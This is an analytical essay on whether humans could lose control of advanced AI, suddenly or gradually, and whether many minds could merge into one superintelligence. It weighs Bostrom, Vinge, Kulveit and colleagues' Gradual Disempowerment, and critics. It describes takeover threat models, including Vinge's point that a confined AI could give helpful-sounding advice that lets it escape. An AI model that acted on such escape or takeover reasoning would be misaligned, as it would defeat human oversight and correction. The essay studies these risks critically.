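# Could humans lose control of advanced machines and be absorbed into a single collective intelligence? The arguments, their assumptions and the objections

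## The two claims and what each assumes

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have long made two predictions about where it could lead. One is that people will lose control of advanced AI systems, so that nobody can direct, correct or stop them. The other is that many minds, whether machines, people or both, will combine into a single intelligence far more able than any person. Fiction tends to treat these as one event, in which machines join together and then take over. The mathematician Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, moved in two sentences from machines conversing with one another to machines taking control, though he did not predict that they would become one mind. But either prediction could come true without the other, and they rest on different assumptions.

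Humans could lose control of machines without any merging into a single intelligence. Competing companies could hand their pricing, purchasing and hiring to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on their surroundings. Rival governments could do the same with military planning. These systems would share no goals and would often work against each other. Control could still pass to these many rival systems if no company or government dared to take its decisions back, because the first to do so would lose to the others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI catastrophes by their causes, describes gradual loss of control similarly, as a risk with many agents behind it and no single defining event.

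The opposite case is a collective that people still direct. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) described a world with one decision-making body at the top, which could take the form of a democratic world republic. Its inhabitants could decide its goals, either directly or through elected representatives. If that republic drew on millions of people and AI systems to work out its policies, it would be a very capable collective with its human members in charge.

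### Losing control, suddenly or by degrees

Definitions of loss of control usually start from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the science by an international group of experts. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition in the report's 2026 edition. Under this definition, control is lost when one or more general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, run "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If people could never regain control, they might go extinct, or they might survive but permanently have little influence.

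The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more broadly than the Safety Report does. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it describes the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A single model that kept ignoring shutdown commands for an afternoon would arguably meet that definition but fall far short of the Safety Report's. A survey of definitions among Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* found the same range, with some definitions including failures that already happen with current systems and others applying only to highly advanced or even superintelligent AI. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, instead proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Two people who disagree about whether humans have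 already lost control may have different grades in mind.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 phrase about extreme cost better fits an economy that could switch off its AI systems tomorrow but would collapse within a month if it did. The 2025 wording doesn't fit that case, because the path to regaining control is clear. Even the 2026 wording fits imperfectly, because each system might still obey its owner although people had lost the ability to change course together. To cover both this case and systems outside anyone's control, "loss of control" can be defined as a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, or can do so only at extreme cost.

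That breadth is necessary because the literature contains two quite different stories. In the older one, AI systems rapidly seize control; *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) associates it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Toby Ord and Bostrom, among others. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 gave two requirements for the commonly discussed scenarios. Some future systems would need abilities well beyond those of systems in 2025, and they would have to use those abilities against human control, either because someone designed them to or because a technical fault caused unintended behaviour. The unintended case is a failure of alignment, the degree to which a system does what the people concerned want.

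The newer claim is that humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and judgement, with no coordinated takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, gave this claim its name. The paper's step-by-step argument relies on existing trends and incentives and does not need any single transformative advance in AI. The loss could happen even if every AI system were well aligned with its owner. If a firm and its competitor both replace their staff with software that does what they ask, the people who used to earn wages from them have less say than before.

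A gradual loss of control may still end as abruptly as any takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a version in which small disruptions accumulate and weaken society until a critical event tips it into catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which proposes warning signs for governments to watch, judges that loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. If so, the warning signs are hard to recognize, because a step such as a bank letting software approve one more class of loan looks routine, while a system copying itself onto a stranger's server is plainly an incident.

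### Kinds of superintelligence, and the singleton

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and its thinking is vastly better in quality, roughly as human thinking is better than that of other animals.

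In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had already drawn part of this distinction. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind running at high speed and "strong superhumanity" for something more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of its own time, would produce even one human insight. The same doubt applies to adding more minds, since a million dogs would not obviously do better than one. As Bostrom also pointed out, adding members helps most when a problem divides into parts that separate workers can handle. It is much less clear that it helps with an idea that no member can grasp.

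Collective superintelligence is also a far stronger notion than collective intelligence, which is a group's ability to solve problems that its members could not solve alone. Hospitals and the scientific profession have collective intelligence, but neither is close to superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, because a collective superintelligence must surpass existing organisations by a wide margin.

The term "singleton" describes power rather than intelligence. Bostrom borrowed it from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, and applied it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its territory, including taxation. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a friendly superintelligent machine that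 nobody could thwart. Even a self-enforcing moral code that spread everywhere would qualify, if its followers favoured one another strongly enough that outsiders found it in their interest to join. The inhabitants of a singleton can have conflicting private aims, as citizens of a liberal democracy do.

A collective superintelligence therefore might not be a singleton, since two could exist and be at war with each other, and a singleton might be no more intelligent than an ordinary government. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he pointed to the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international bodies. The trend is real, but extrapolating it to a single world authority is a big step. The United Nations has almost four times as many member states as it had at its founding, so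 the number of political units can increase even while international institutions grow.

### Three things that go by the name of merger

"Merger" means the combining of separate minds or systems into one agent, and people use the word for three processes with little in common.

AI systems could combine. They are software, and many agents may be running copies of the same underlying model. They can exchange data quickly, and in principle one system could take over another's memory or rewrite its goals.

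People and machines could form one network, connected by messages, search engines, shared records and AI tools, in which everyone keeps a separate brain. Writers who use the term "global brain" usually mean this kind of network.

Human brains could also be physically linked to one another. Each brain would need a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from a brain or writes signals into it.

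Evidence about one of these processes is of very little use in judging the others. If two copies of a program cooperate reliably, that may be because they are identical, which no two people are. Even if a surgeon can pass a simple signal from one person's brain to another's, the two people may still want different things. Much of the confident writing about merger treats an easy result from one process as evidence for a harder one.

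### Capability and unity

A collective's capability is easy to confuse with its unity. A collective is capable if it solves more problems than its members could separately, and unified if it acts on one set of goals.

A market has a great deal of capability but very little unity. Bread reaches a city of ten million people every morning although nobody plans the whole supply, and prices reflect information about harvests, fuel and demand that no single trader has. But the traders don't share a goal of feeding the city. They want different things, many want their competitors to fail, and nobody could decide to have the market feed another city instead. A small cult that obeys one leader in everything has plenty of unity, but it may solve fewer problems than its brightest member would alone.

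Researchers can test a group's capability by giving it a task and comparing its result with that of its best member, or with the members' separate efforts added together. To test its unity, they check whether treating the group as a single actor with its own goals predicts its joint behaviour well. If it does, the group is a group agent. Economists and computer scientists often represent a single set of goals as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number showing how much an agent prefers it. The unity test is harder for a group to pass when the common goal requires large sacrifices from some members, because allies who cooperate only for their own benefit look much like parts of one agent while everybody is gaining.

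The distinction matters because capability is easier to produce than unity, and writers then assume that unity follows. One current idea, patchwork artificial general intelligence (AGI), is that general intelligence might appear first in a network of limited agents with complementary skills, before any one system has it. Such a network could be immensely capable, but that wouldn't settle whether it would want anything as a network. In Bostrom's book, a collective superintelligence can be loosely or tightly integrated, and it would begin to resemble one large mind only if tightly integrated.

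However, capable AI systems can be dangerous even without a common purpose. A network of such systems could not plot against humanity, but people might still be unable to steer it, just as a financial crash can happen without anyone intending it.

### Where the ideas came from

The idea that people could gradually lose control of machines is over 160 years old. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent *Darwin Among the Machines* to a Christchurch newspaper under the name "Cellarius". He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, which people were breeding by keeping the useful ones. In his account, people lose control without a fight. More men each day spend their lives tending and improving machines, until people are to machines what dogs and horses are to people, kindly treated but not in charge. Butler also saw that this was held back by machines'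 dependence on people, who would have to build, fuel and repair them until machines could reproduce by themselves.

Butler's remedy, in the same mock-solemn tone, was to destroy every machine at once. If readers replied that this was impossible, he took that as proof that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". But it would prove only that people depend on machines. They lose control only if they also cannot change what the machines do. People depend on sewers, for example, without being governed by them. Still, Butler did identify a link between dependence and loss of control, since it is hard to bargain over something one cannot give up.

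Turing described a faster version in a talk for BBC radio. He imagined a machine that learns from experience under a schoolmaster, with one key for pleasure and another for pain. Once such a method had started, he thought, it would not take long to outstrip human powers. The machines would not die, and they could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits", so people should expect them to take control at some stage. He compared this to Butler's novel *Erewhon*, though *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that the machines in the novel never take control. Conversation would make the machines more capable, but Turing gave no reason why they should agree on anything, or why superior ability should lead to control.

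The statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition contains the whole problem of control. Good also thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, which it did not.

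At a symposium sponsored by NASA in 1993, Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, two of which join people with computers. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as one entity. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge suspected that networks and interfaces would be a much easier route than AI alone, and he already saw a "group mind" in Usenet, the discussion system whose members helped one another keep the world's computers running. He expected the strongest minds of the future to be able to copy and merge pieces of themselves. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

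He did not explain how a network would wake up. His essay relies on bandwidth, the amount of information a connection can carry, and he suggested that it might one day help to mark where one self stops and another begins. Usenet illustrates the problem with relying on bandwidth. Its members solved problems that none could have solved alone, but they were also famous for quarrelling, and the much faster connections built since 1993 have not stopped people from quarrelling online.

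Vinge argued more carefully that people could not stop any of this. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he reasoned, so a government that forbids one ensures that someone else gets it first. He also argued that confining the machine would fail, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of thinking time to devise advice that sounded helpful but also let it escape.

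### The assumptions

These arguments, old and new, depend on premises that people can examine separately. The claim that humans will lose control by degrees needs five:

- AI can replace most human work and judgement.
- Competition rewards those who hand decisions over to AI.
- Institutions serve people mainly because they need them.
- Resistance to the change fails.
- The change cannot be reversed.

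The sudden form assumes less, since a system able to overpower its makers does not need anyone to depend on it economically first. The gradual form depends heavily on the premise about institutions. If governments look after citizens only because they need their taxes and labour, then replacing the labour removes the reason. If laws, elections and loyalty also protect citizens independently of that need, people could lose most of their jobs and keep most of their influence. In either form, a setback that people could reverse after a few decades would not count as loss of control.

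The claim that separate minds will merge into one agent needs a different five:

- The members can communicate cheaply.
- Their goals are compatible, or they can bargain them into one.
- They can enforce the agreements they make.
- Combining beats staying separate.
- No rival or regulator prevents it.

The claim about capability may need only easy communication and some gain from working together. The claim about unity also needs the premises about goals and enforcement, and most of the dispute is about those. Technology could make unity easier or harder. Bostrom expected better surveillance and reliable lie detection to make a singleton easier to form, and widespread cryptography to make some kinds harder. He also listed extra bureaucracy among the disadvantages of some singletons, which affects whether combining is worthwhile.

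The two claims make conflicting assumptions about competition. The first assumes that rivalry between firms and between states drives people to hand decisions over to machines, while the second assumes that rivalry among the members gives way so that they can merge into one agent. The two could happen in sequence, with competing systems taking over the work and combining later, but evidence of fierce competition today supports the first claim and counts somewhat against the second. Bostrom listed escape from arms races among the chief advantages of a singleton. A singleton that people directed might therefore halt the race that was causing them to lose control. But if it turned bad, there would be no neighbouring state that could overtake it, take in people who fled or serve as an example.

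## The argument that human influence would erode step by step

Most discussion of a slow loss of control starts from *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025. They use "alignment" for economies and governments as well as for AI systems. They don't claim that existing institutions are just or that everyone is happy with them, only that there is some alignment to lose. They make six claims, in this order:

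1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, and the systems rely on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, people will have less influence of either kind, and the results may drift away from what they want.
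4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift, and especially if they drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

The main dispute is over whether institutions that need people less would also serve them less. Few people would deny that markets and governments give people some of what they want, or that trouble in one can spread to the other. The claim about harmful rewards is somewhat different because it doesn't require anyone to lose a job. A betting company already profits from customers who can't stop betting, and software that found those customers more reliably would do more harm even if the company kept all its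 staff.

### Deliberate control and dependence

People exercise explicit control when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose a product that fits their values. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control, which comes from dependence, may matter more. In their example, someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, transport workers and baristas all do their part, mostly for the money. None of them needs to care about the drinker, who has money to spend mainly because someone pays for the drinker's own work. Nobody exercises this influence on purpose, and it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

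Explicit control often depends on implicit control. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers' labor. If machines could replace them immediately, the strikers would lose their leverage. A vote, by contrast, counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Much of the disagreement about the argument is over how much protection votes and laws would give on their own.

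### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Kulveit and colleagues took these figures from data they consulted in December 2024, and say labour's share has stayed near that level for over a century. The two shares total more than 100% because the first is a share of what the country spends and the second is a share of what it earns. In such an economy, people do most of the producing and also decide, by what they buy, most of what gets produced.

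Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still decided what to calculate, and displaced workers could often move to more complicated work. AI might do the complicated work too. Wages would then shrink as a share of the economy, and so would household spending, unless households received money some other way.

Employers could erode human influence without intending to. A company that has people check every decision is slower than a rival that doesn't. Training an expert takes years, while a copy of a program needs only the computing power to run it. Minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions apply to workers and have few equivalents for software. Even before the machines are ready, firms and students who expect AI to take over a skill have less reason to invest in learning it, so fewer people will be good at it.

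Rising wages in the early years would not refute this argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simple model, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages first grow and then collapse before machines have taken over the last task. Wages may rise at first because human work becomes more valuable while people are still needed for the tasks machines can't do. The model assumes that the tasks left to people fall to zero within a fixed time, so it illustrates a possible path rather than predicting one.

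### Getting poorer, and getting richer with less say

Total wages can rise even when labour's share of income falls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages, and that labour's share then falls to 10%. Total wages would fall to 30 if AI tripled output, but rise to 100 if AI increased it tenfold.

| | At the start | Output triples | Output grows tenfold |
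|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| All other income | 40 | 270 | 900 |

Total wages equal labour's share of income multiplied by output. If that share falls from 60% to 10%, output must grow more than sixfold before workers earn more than they did. If output triples, their pay halves. If it grows tenfold, they earn about two-thirds more than before, but their share of the power to decide what the economy makes still falls from 60% to 10%, because that power depends on their share of income.

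Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people keep or even increase their wealth but lose influence compared with the rest of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Whether halved wages would amount to absolute disempowerment depends on what things cost.

A relative loss can also become an absolute one if scarce things become more expensive. The supply of land doesn't grow tenfold when output does. If the price of land rose tenfold along with total spending, the workers with wages of 100 could buy only a sixth of the land that wages of 60 used to buy. They might have nearly free entertainment and very good medicine but be unable to afford somewhere to live.

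People disagree about whether a purely relative loss of influence would be bad. In a forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and that people don't generally regret it. The comparison is limited because the aristocrats' power went to other people, and their children could become engineers or factory owners. It may still persuade someone who thinks AI systems could have interests of their own that matter morally, but anyone who rules that out will think nobody has gained the power that humans lost.

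### Culture

Culture here means beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as evolving, with some ideas spreading from person to person more successfully than others. Many harmful ideas spread well, but until now the harm has had a limit, because a doctrine that ruined everyone who held it would run out of followers. If AI systems could invent, select and pass on ideas among themselves, an idea could spread even if it was disastrous for people.

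Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The researchers accept that this did little harm. It's also a mixed example, because people did most of the spreading, out of amusement or alarm.

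Humans could also lose influence over culture in more ordinary ways. Patience and affection are scarce, and AI companions can supply something like them without limit. Societies took decades to grow wary of spam and online propaganda, and AI could produce new forms of both faster than people learn to recognize them. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a relative loss of influence with the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and connections between tribes are in some ways livelier than ever, although their cultures are marginal within modern states. An absolute loss would leave people with a culture that they could no longer understand or that worked against them.

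Tom Davidson, who wrote the long critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, considers the point about the lost limit one of the paper's best, but doubts that it leads to the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe. Even if AI produced nearly everything that people read and watch, he argues, people with money would still decide what sold, and they would tend to copy those who were visibly doing well. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what those buyers want. He cited anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no economic power but influence political argument among far richer people in the United States. Davidson answered that people would still own the AI systems that made the content. But people also own the websites that publish clickbait today, and this hasn't led them to publish less of it.

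### The state

Governments have needed their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Even dictators need people, at least to staff the secret police. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence on citizens helped push states towards more inclusive institutions, and Kulveit and colleagues build on his argument. A state has a reason to open schools if it needs skilled workers, and to grant rights if it needs willing soldiers.

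AI could remove several of these reasons at once. If most tax came from the profits of AI-run companies, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens' education and health. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families too badly risks a coup. Replacing them with automated forces, which have no families, could remove both constraints. Better surveillance could also let a government break up a protest before it started. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

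The closest thing to a real case is the "rentier state", which is funded largely by oil or similar income and so depends less on taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues cite research showing that such states tend to become more independent of their citizens. Norway is an obvious exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. This suggests established institutions can survive when a state becomes less dependent on its people, even if that dependence helped to create them. But Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work.

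### How each makes the others worse

A natural objection is that these systems keep one another in check. For example, governments regulate markets, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues answer that harm can spread just as easily through the same connections. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. Companies that have invested heavily in AI already own most of the largest social media sites, which gives them a way to influence how people feel about AI.

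Fixing one part of society can also weaken human influence over the part that does the fixing. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, households have money again, but the government no longer needs their taxes and they rely on its payments. If it restricts AI-made media to protect human culture, it gains power over what citizens hear, including about the government itself. Giving voters more direct power has the opposite weakness, because AI-made culture that has shaped their views can then influence the state through them.

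Davidson asked why the three systems wouldn't reinforce one another for the better, given that they start out in reasonable shape. This is a fair question that the argument doesn't fully settle. The examples show that harm can spread from one system to another, but not that harm spreads more than correction does. Tobacco illustrates both, because lawsuits, taxes and health campaigns later went through the same courts, legislatures and media and cut smoking sharply. But the voters and juries involved still had their ordinary influence, which people would lose if the argument is right.

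### Kasirzadeh's collapse

A year earlier, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh described another slow route to disaster in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which lesser harms from AI build up and weaken society until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals hack connected appliances to steal people's identities, and surveillance has spread to democracies. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. These figures are part of the story, not a forecast. Society is still functioning when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power grids on three continents.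 Already unstable markets crash. People who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

In Kasirzadeh's account, people lose their future because civilization breaks down. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, everything might work very well and GDP might rise every year, but less and less of it would benefit people, and this would require no shock. Kasirzadeh's account does not require AI that does most jobs better than people, since badly made or misused systems could cause enough damage. *Why do we need social singularity?* treats the two as examples of one kind of scenario, which is reasonable as far as their pace goes, but evidence for one may do little to support the other. A run of AI-assisted attacks on power grids would support Kasirzadeh's account, while a steady fall in labour's share of income would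 be more relevant to *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilization, citing how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. This supports the claim that a failure could spread everywhere, but it gives little support to the claim that nobody could recover. Trade and travel resumed after the pandemic, and the connections that spread a failure can also carry help.

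### AI systems loyal to their users

The most common objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that AI systems that really served their users would not let them lose their influence. In notes he described as very rough, Davidson argued that presidents and heads of AI companies could ask a truthful AI adviser where things were heading, and would act if they learned they were about to lose power. In his view, the convincing versions of the argument either involve AI systems that fail to do what people want or end with a few people holding nearly all the power. He guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was about ten times less likely than either of these.

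In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit answered by asking whom such a system would be loyal to. The most capable AI comes from powerful companies and governments, and it will probably serve them before a person at home. He doubted that even the heads of these institutions control them. In his exchange with Davidson, he mentioned the British tax authority, which collects money in the King's name although the King has no say over it. An AI system loyal to "the state" might similarly leave officials approving whatever it proposed. One loyal to the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and people would fight that.

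Another participant objected that kings didn't lose their power so quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II lost his throne. The example fits a violent takeover at least as well as a slow drift, although it shows that a king can keep his title after losing the power that went with it.

One of the paper's co-authors argued in the discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* that even if everybody had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve problems that need collective action. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* compares this with climate change, where the response has been inadequate despite decades of clear warnings from scientists to governments.

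For example, one company might tell its AI to make the company as strong as possible, while a rival adds the condition that its managers must stay in charge. If the condition slows the rival down, the first company wins. But it might barely slow the rival down, because a loyal AI could compete just as hard and leave only the big questions to people, such as what to do with the profits. The race is much more dangerous if human control means approving thousands of decisions a day than if it means setting the goals and reading an honest report once a month. Davidson also thought coordination wouldn't be too hard, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and they deal with each other repeatedly.

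Loyal AI is a good answer to the claim that every human would lose influence, but it offers much less to an ordinary employee. An honest AI adviser can warn both a president and a former accountant that a law is about to get worse, but only the president has the power to change it.

### Living on capital and transfers

If wages disappear, people could live on what they own or on what the state pays them. In the tenfold case above, a 50% tax on the 900 of other income would raise 450. Added to wages of 100, that would give workers 550 out of 1,000, or 55% of all income, close to the 60% they began with. If output only triples, workers would still receive 55%, which is 165 compared with the original 60. This calculation leaves out existing taxes and any effect of the new tax on growth, but it shows that such a society could afford to look after everyone.

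Davidson goes further and asks why AI systems would own anything. If they don't, all the income from capital belongs to people in the first place. Even AI systems that earned wages might save nothing, because anyone with enough computing power can run more copies, and competition among them would push their pay down to the cost of running them. He accepts that this points to extreme inequality between people, since few own much capital.

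Kulveit's replies question whether owners could keep what they have, since it is hard to own a fair share of an economy that is changing completely. England's landed aristocracy was rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but still lost ground to entrepreneurs. At the time of Davidson's debate with his critics, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. One participant argued that such rules exclude AI systems at least as firmly as people. If so, the rules explain inequality among people but not why people would lose out to machines.

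Property and pensions also last only as long as a state protects them. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on a payment can't replace it when it stops. Davidson suggested that the state could tax AI once, give everybody a fund, and require by law that they invest it and spend only the returns. Nobody would then need to vote for the payments every year. The design is sensible, but a later government could change the law or take the funds. Redistribution therefore works only if the state keeps protecting people whose work it no longer needs. Kulveit calls this sort of reply a shell game, because each fix moves the difficult problem to a different institution.

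### Taking the decisions back

A slow change gives people time to see it coming. Davidson thought this was a reason to leave most of the work on the problem until later. A takeover might be complete before anyone could respond, but people who were losing influence gradually would understand the problem better as it developed, would have strong reason to fix it, and could use better AI to do so. If the law still gave them the final say, they could also vote to reverse course.

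*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that losses of control could be too subtle to detect until people have already given up their authority. Competition is a bigger obstacle to keeping control than late detection. Every limit on AI means giving up some benefit, and the greater the benefit, the more reason companies have to get round the limit. A country that gave up the benefits would also become weaker relative to one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the most powerful economies could end up as those where people had the least influence.

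Some leaders might not want to reverse course. One co-author imagined a ruler who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI system run things afterwards. Whether enough other people would resist is partly a historical question.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. It states that depending on AI need not lead to either. By this standard, a parliament might keep its right to pass laws and still be permanently disempowered, if no one could carry out its order to shut a system down. A country could hand over a great deal of work to AI without being permanently disempowered, as long as it could take the work back on terms people would accept.

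By this standard, the case for irreversibility is strongest once machines have replaced soldiers and police, because people can then no longer force a change by refusing orders or revolting. Before that point, a determined majority could probably reverse course, though doing so might cause years of recession.

### What the argument depends on

The argument depends most on the premise that institutions serve people mainly because they need them. If that premise is true, it is a problem for both loyal AI and redistribution, which rely on some institution continuing to protect people it no longer needs.

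One piece of evidence against the premise is that rich countries spend enormous sums on retired people and on people too disabled to work, few of whom will ever pay the money back. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen adds that a single individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. But pensioners can vote, and younger workers have reason to support them because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. The lone individual is protected by rules that also protect millions of people the economy does need. No country has yet had an economy that needs almost nobody, so neither view has been tested directly.

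In Kulveit and colleagues' account, rivalry between companies and between countries erodes human influence, so AI systems don't need to collude. Cowen's main objection therefore misses the argument. He sees no reason to expect AI systems to collude against humans, and he thinks those in China and those in America are especially unlikely to. His other question, when humans were ever in control, is harder to answer. A majority of voters today can't just order a particular company to switch off a data centre. If people have only ever had partial influence over their institutions, Kulveit and colleagues still need to explain how much less would be a catastrophe.

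Kulveit has also written about why clever people seem to avoid the argument. He suggests that they turn to more familiar dangers, or that their employers and careers give them little reason to think about it. He may be right about some of them, but that wouldn't make the argument stronger. In the same essay he agrees that gradual loss of control matters most if people don't lose control suddenly first, but notes that it would make coups more likely.

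This kind of argument describes the direction of change but not its speed. The same incentives could reduce labour's share of income from 60% to 50% and leave it there for a generation, or take it most of the way to zero in ten years. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still have to find the thresholds beyond which people could no longer recover their influence. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for more concrete scenarios and more definite factual claims. Without them, it is difficult to say what evidence would count against the argument.

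The argument can't establish how likely the outcome is either. Kulveit and colleagues give no estimate of their own, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who put the chance of extinction by a gradual handover at 50%, mostly between 2030 and 2040. That is his personal judgement and does not follow from the mechanism. The outcome requires all five premises of the gradual form to hold, from AI that can do most work to a change that nobody can reverse. Someone who gave each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of the outcome at 59%. At 60% each, it would be about 8%.

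## Historical evidence on whether societies would resist or adapt

The claim that humans will gradually lose control assumes that resistance fails. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, disputes this in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He objects that Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Kasirzadeh, in her account of accumulating harms, describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Both accounts largely leave out strikes, new laws and riots, which could counteract it.

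This criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and redistribution and argue that such checks would weaken as people lost influence. Jedlička also notes that they mention revolution, which they expect AI-equipped security forces to contain. But they say little about who would organise resistance, against whom, and how early.

### How people might change the course of events

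Jedlička begins with the fact that people respond to what they believe about a technology, whether or not the belief is true. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, he thinks that whether AI caused a round of lay-offs matters less than whether the public blames AI for it. A belief can also make itself false, for example, if a government expects machines to take over and regulates early enough to prevent it.

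Beliefs become more powerful when people organise around them. Marx predicted a conflict between workers and owners, and his followers built movements that helped bring it about. Jedlička imagines two camps forming around AI. "AI-loyalists" would include employees of AI companies and everyone else whose income depended on those companies. Their opponents would be people who had lost their jobs or their independence. He sees early signs of opposition in hunger strikes, in attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and in the Writers Guild of America's demands in 2023 for protective rules on AI.

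Institutions also shape what happens, because early choices are hard to undo, which economists call lock-in. A company's decisions about which data to train on, or whether to let anyone download a model, may affect its later systems. Institutions differ between regions too. Jedlička thinks the European Union, which has strong workers' rights and social security, may cope with job losses better than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both how AI spreads and what people hear about it. People might therefore lose influence in one region and keep it in another, unless the regions that adopted AI fastest became strong enough to dictate to the rest, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

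His last mechanism is people's personal relationships with AI. He describes a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds with non-speaking robots within days and relied on them for comfort while apart from their mothers. People who grew up with such companions might later defend AI in politics. Others might resent a machine that watched them and told them what to do. Psychologists call the urge to win back a freedom that seems threatened "reactance".

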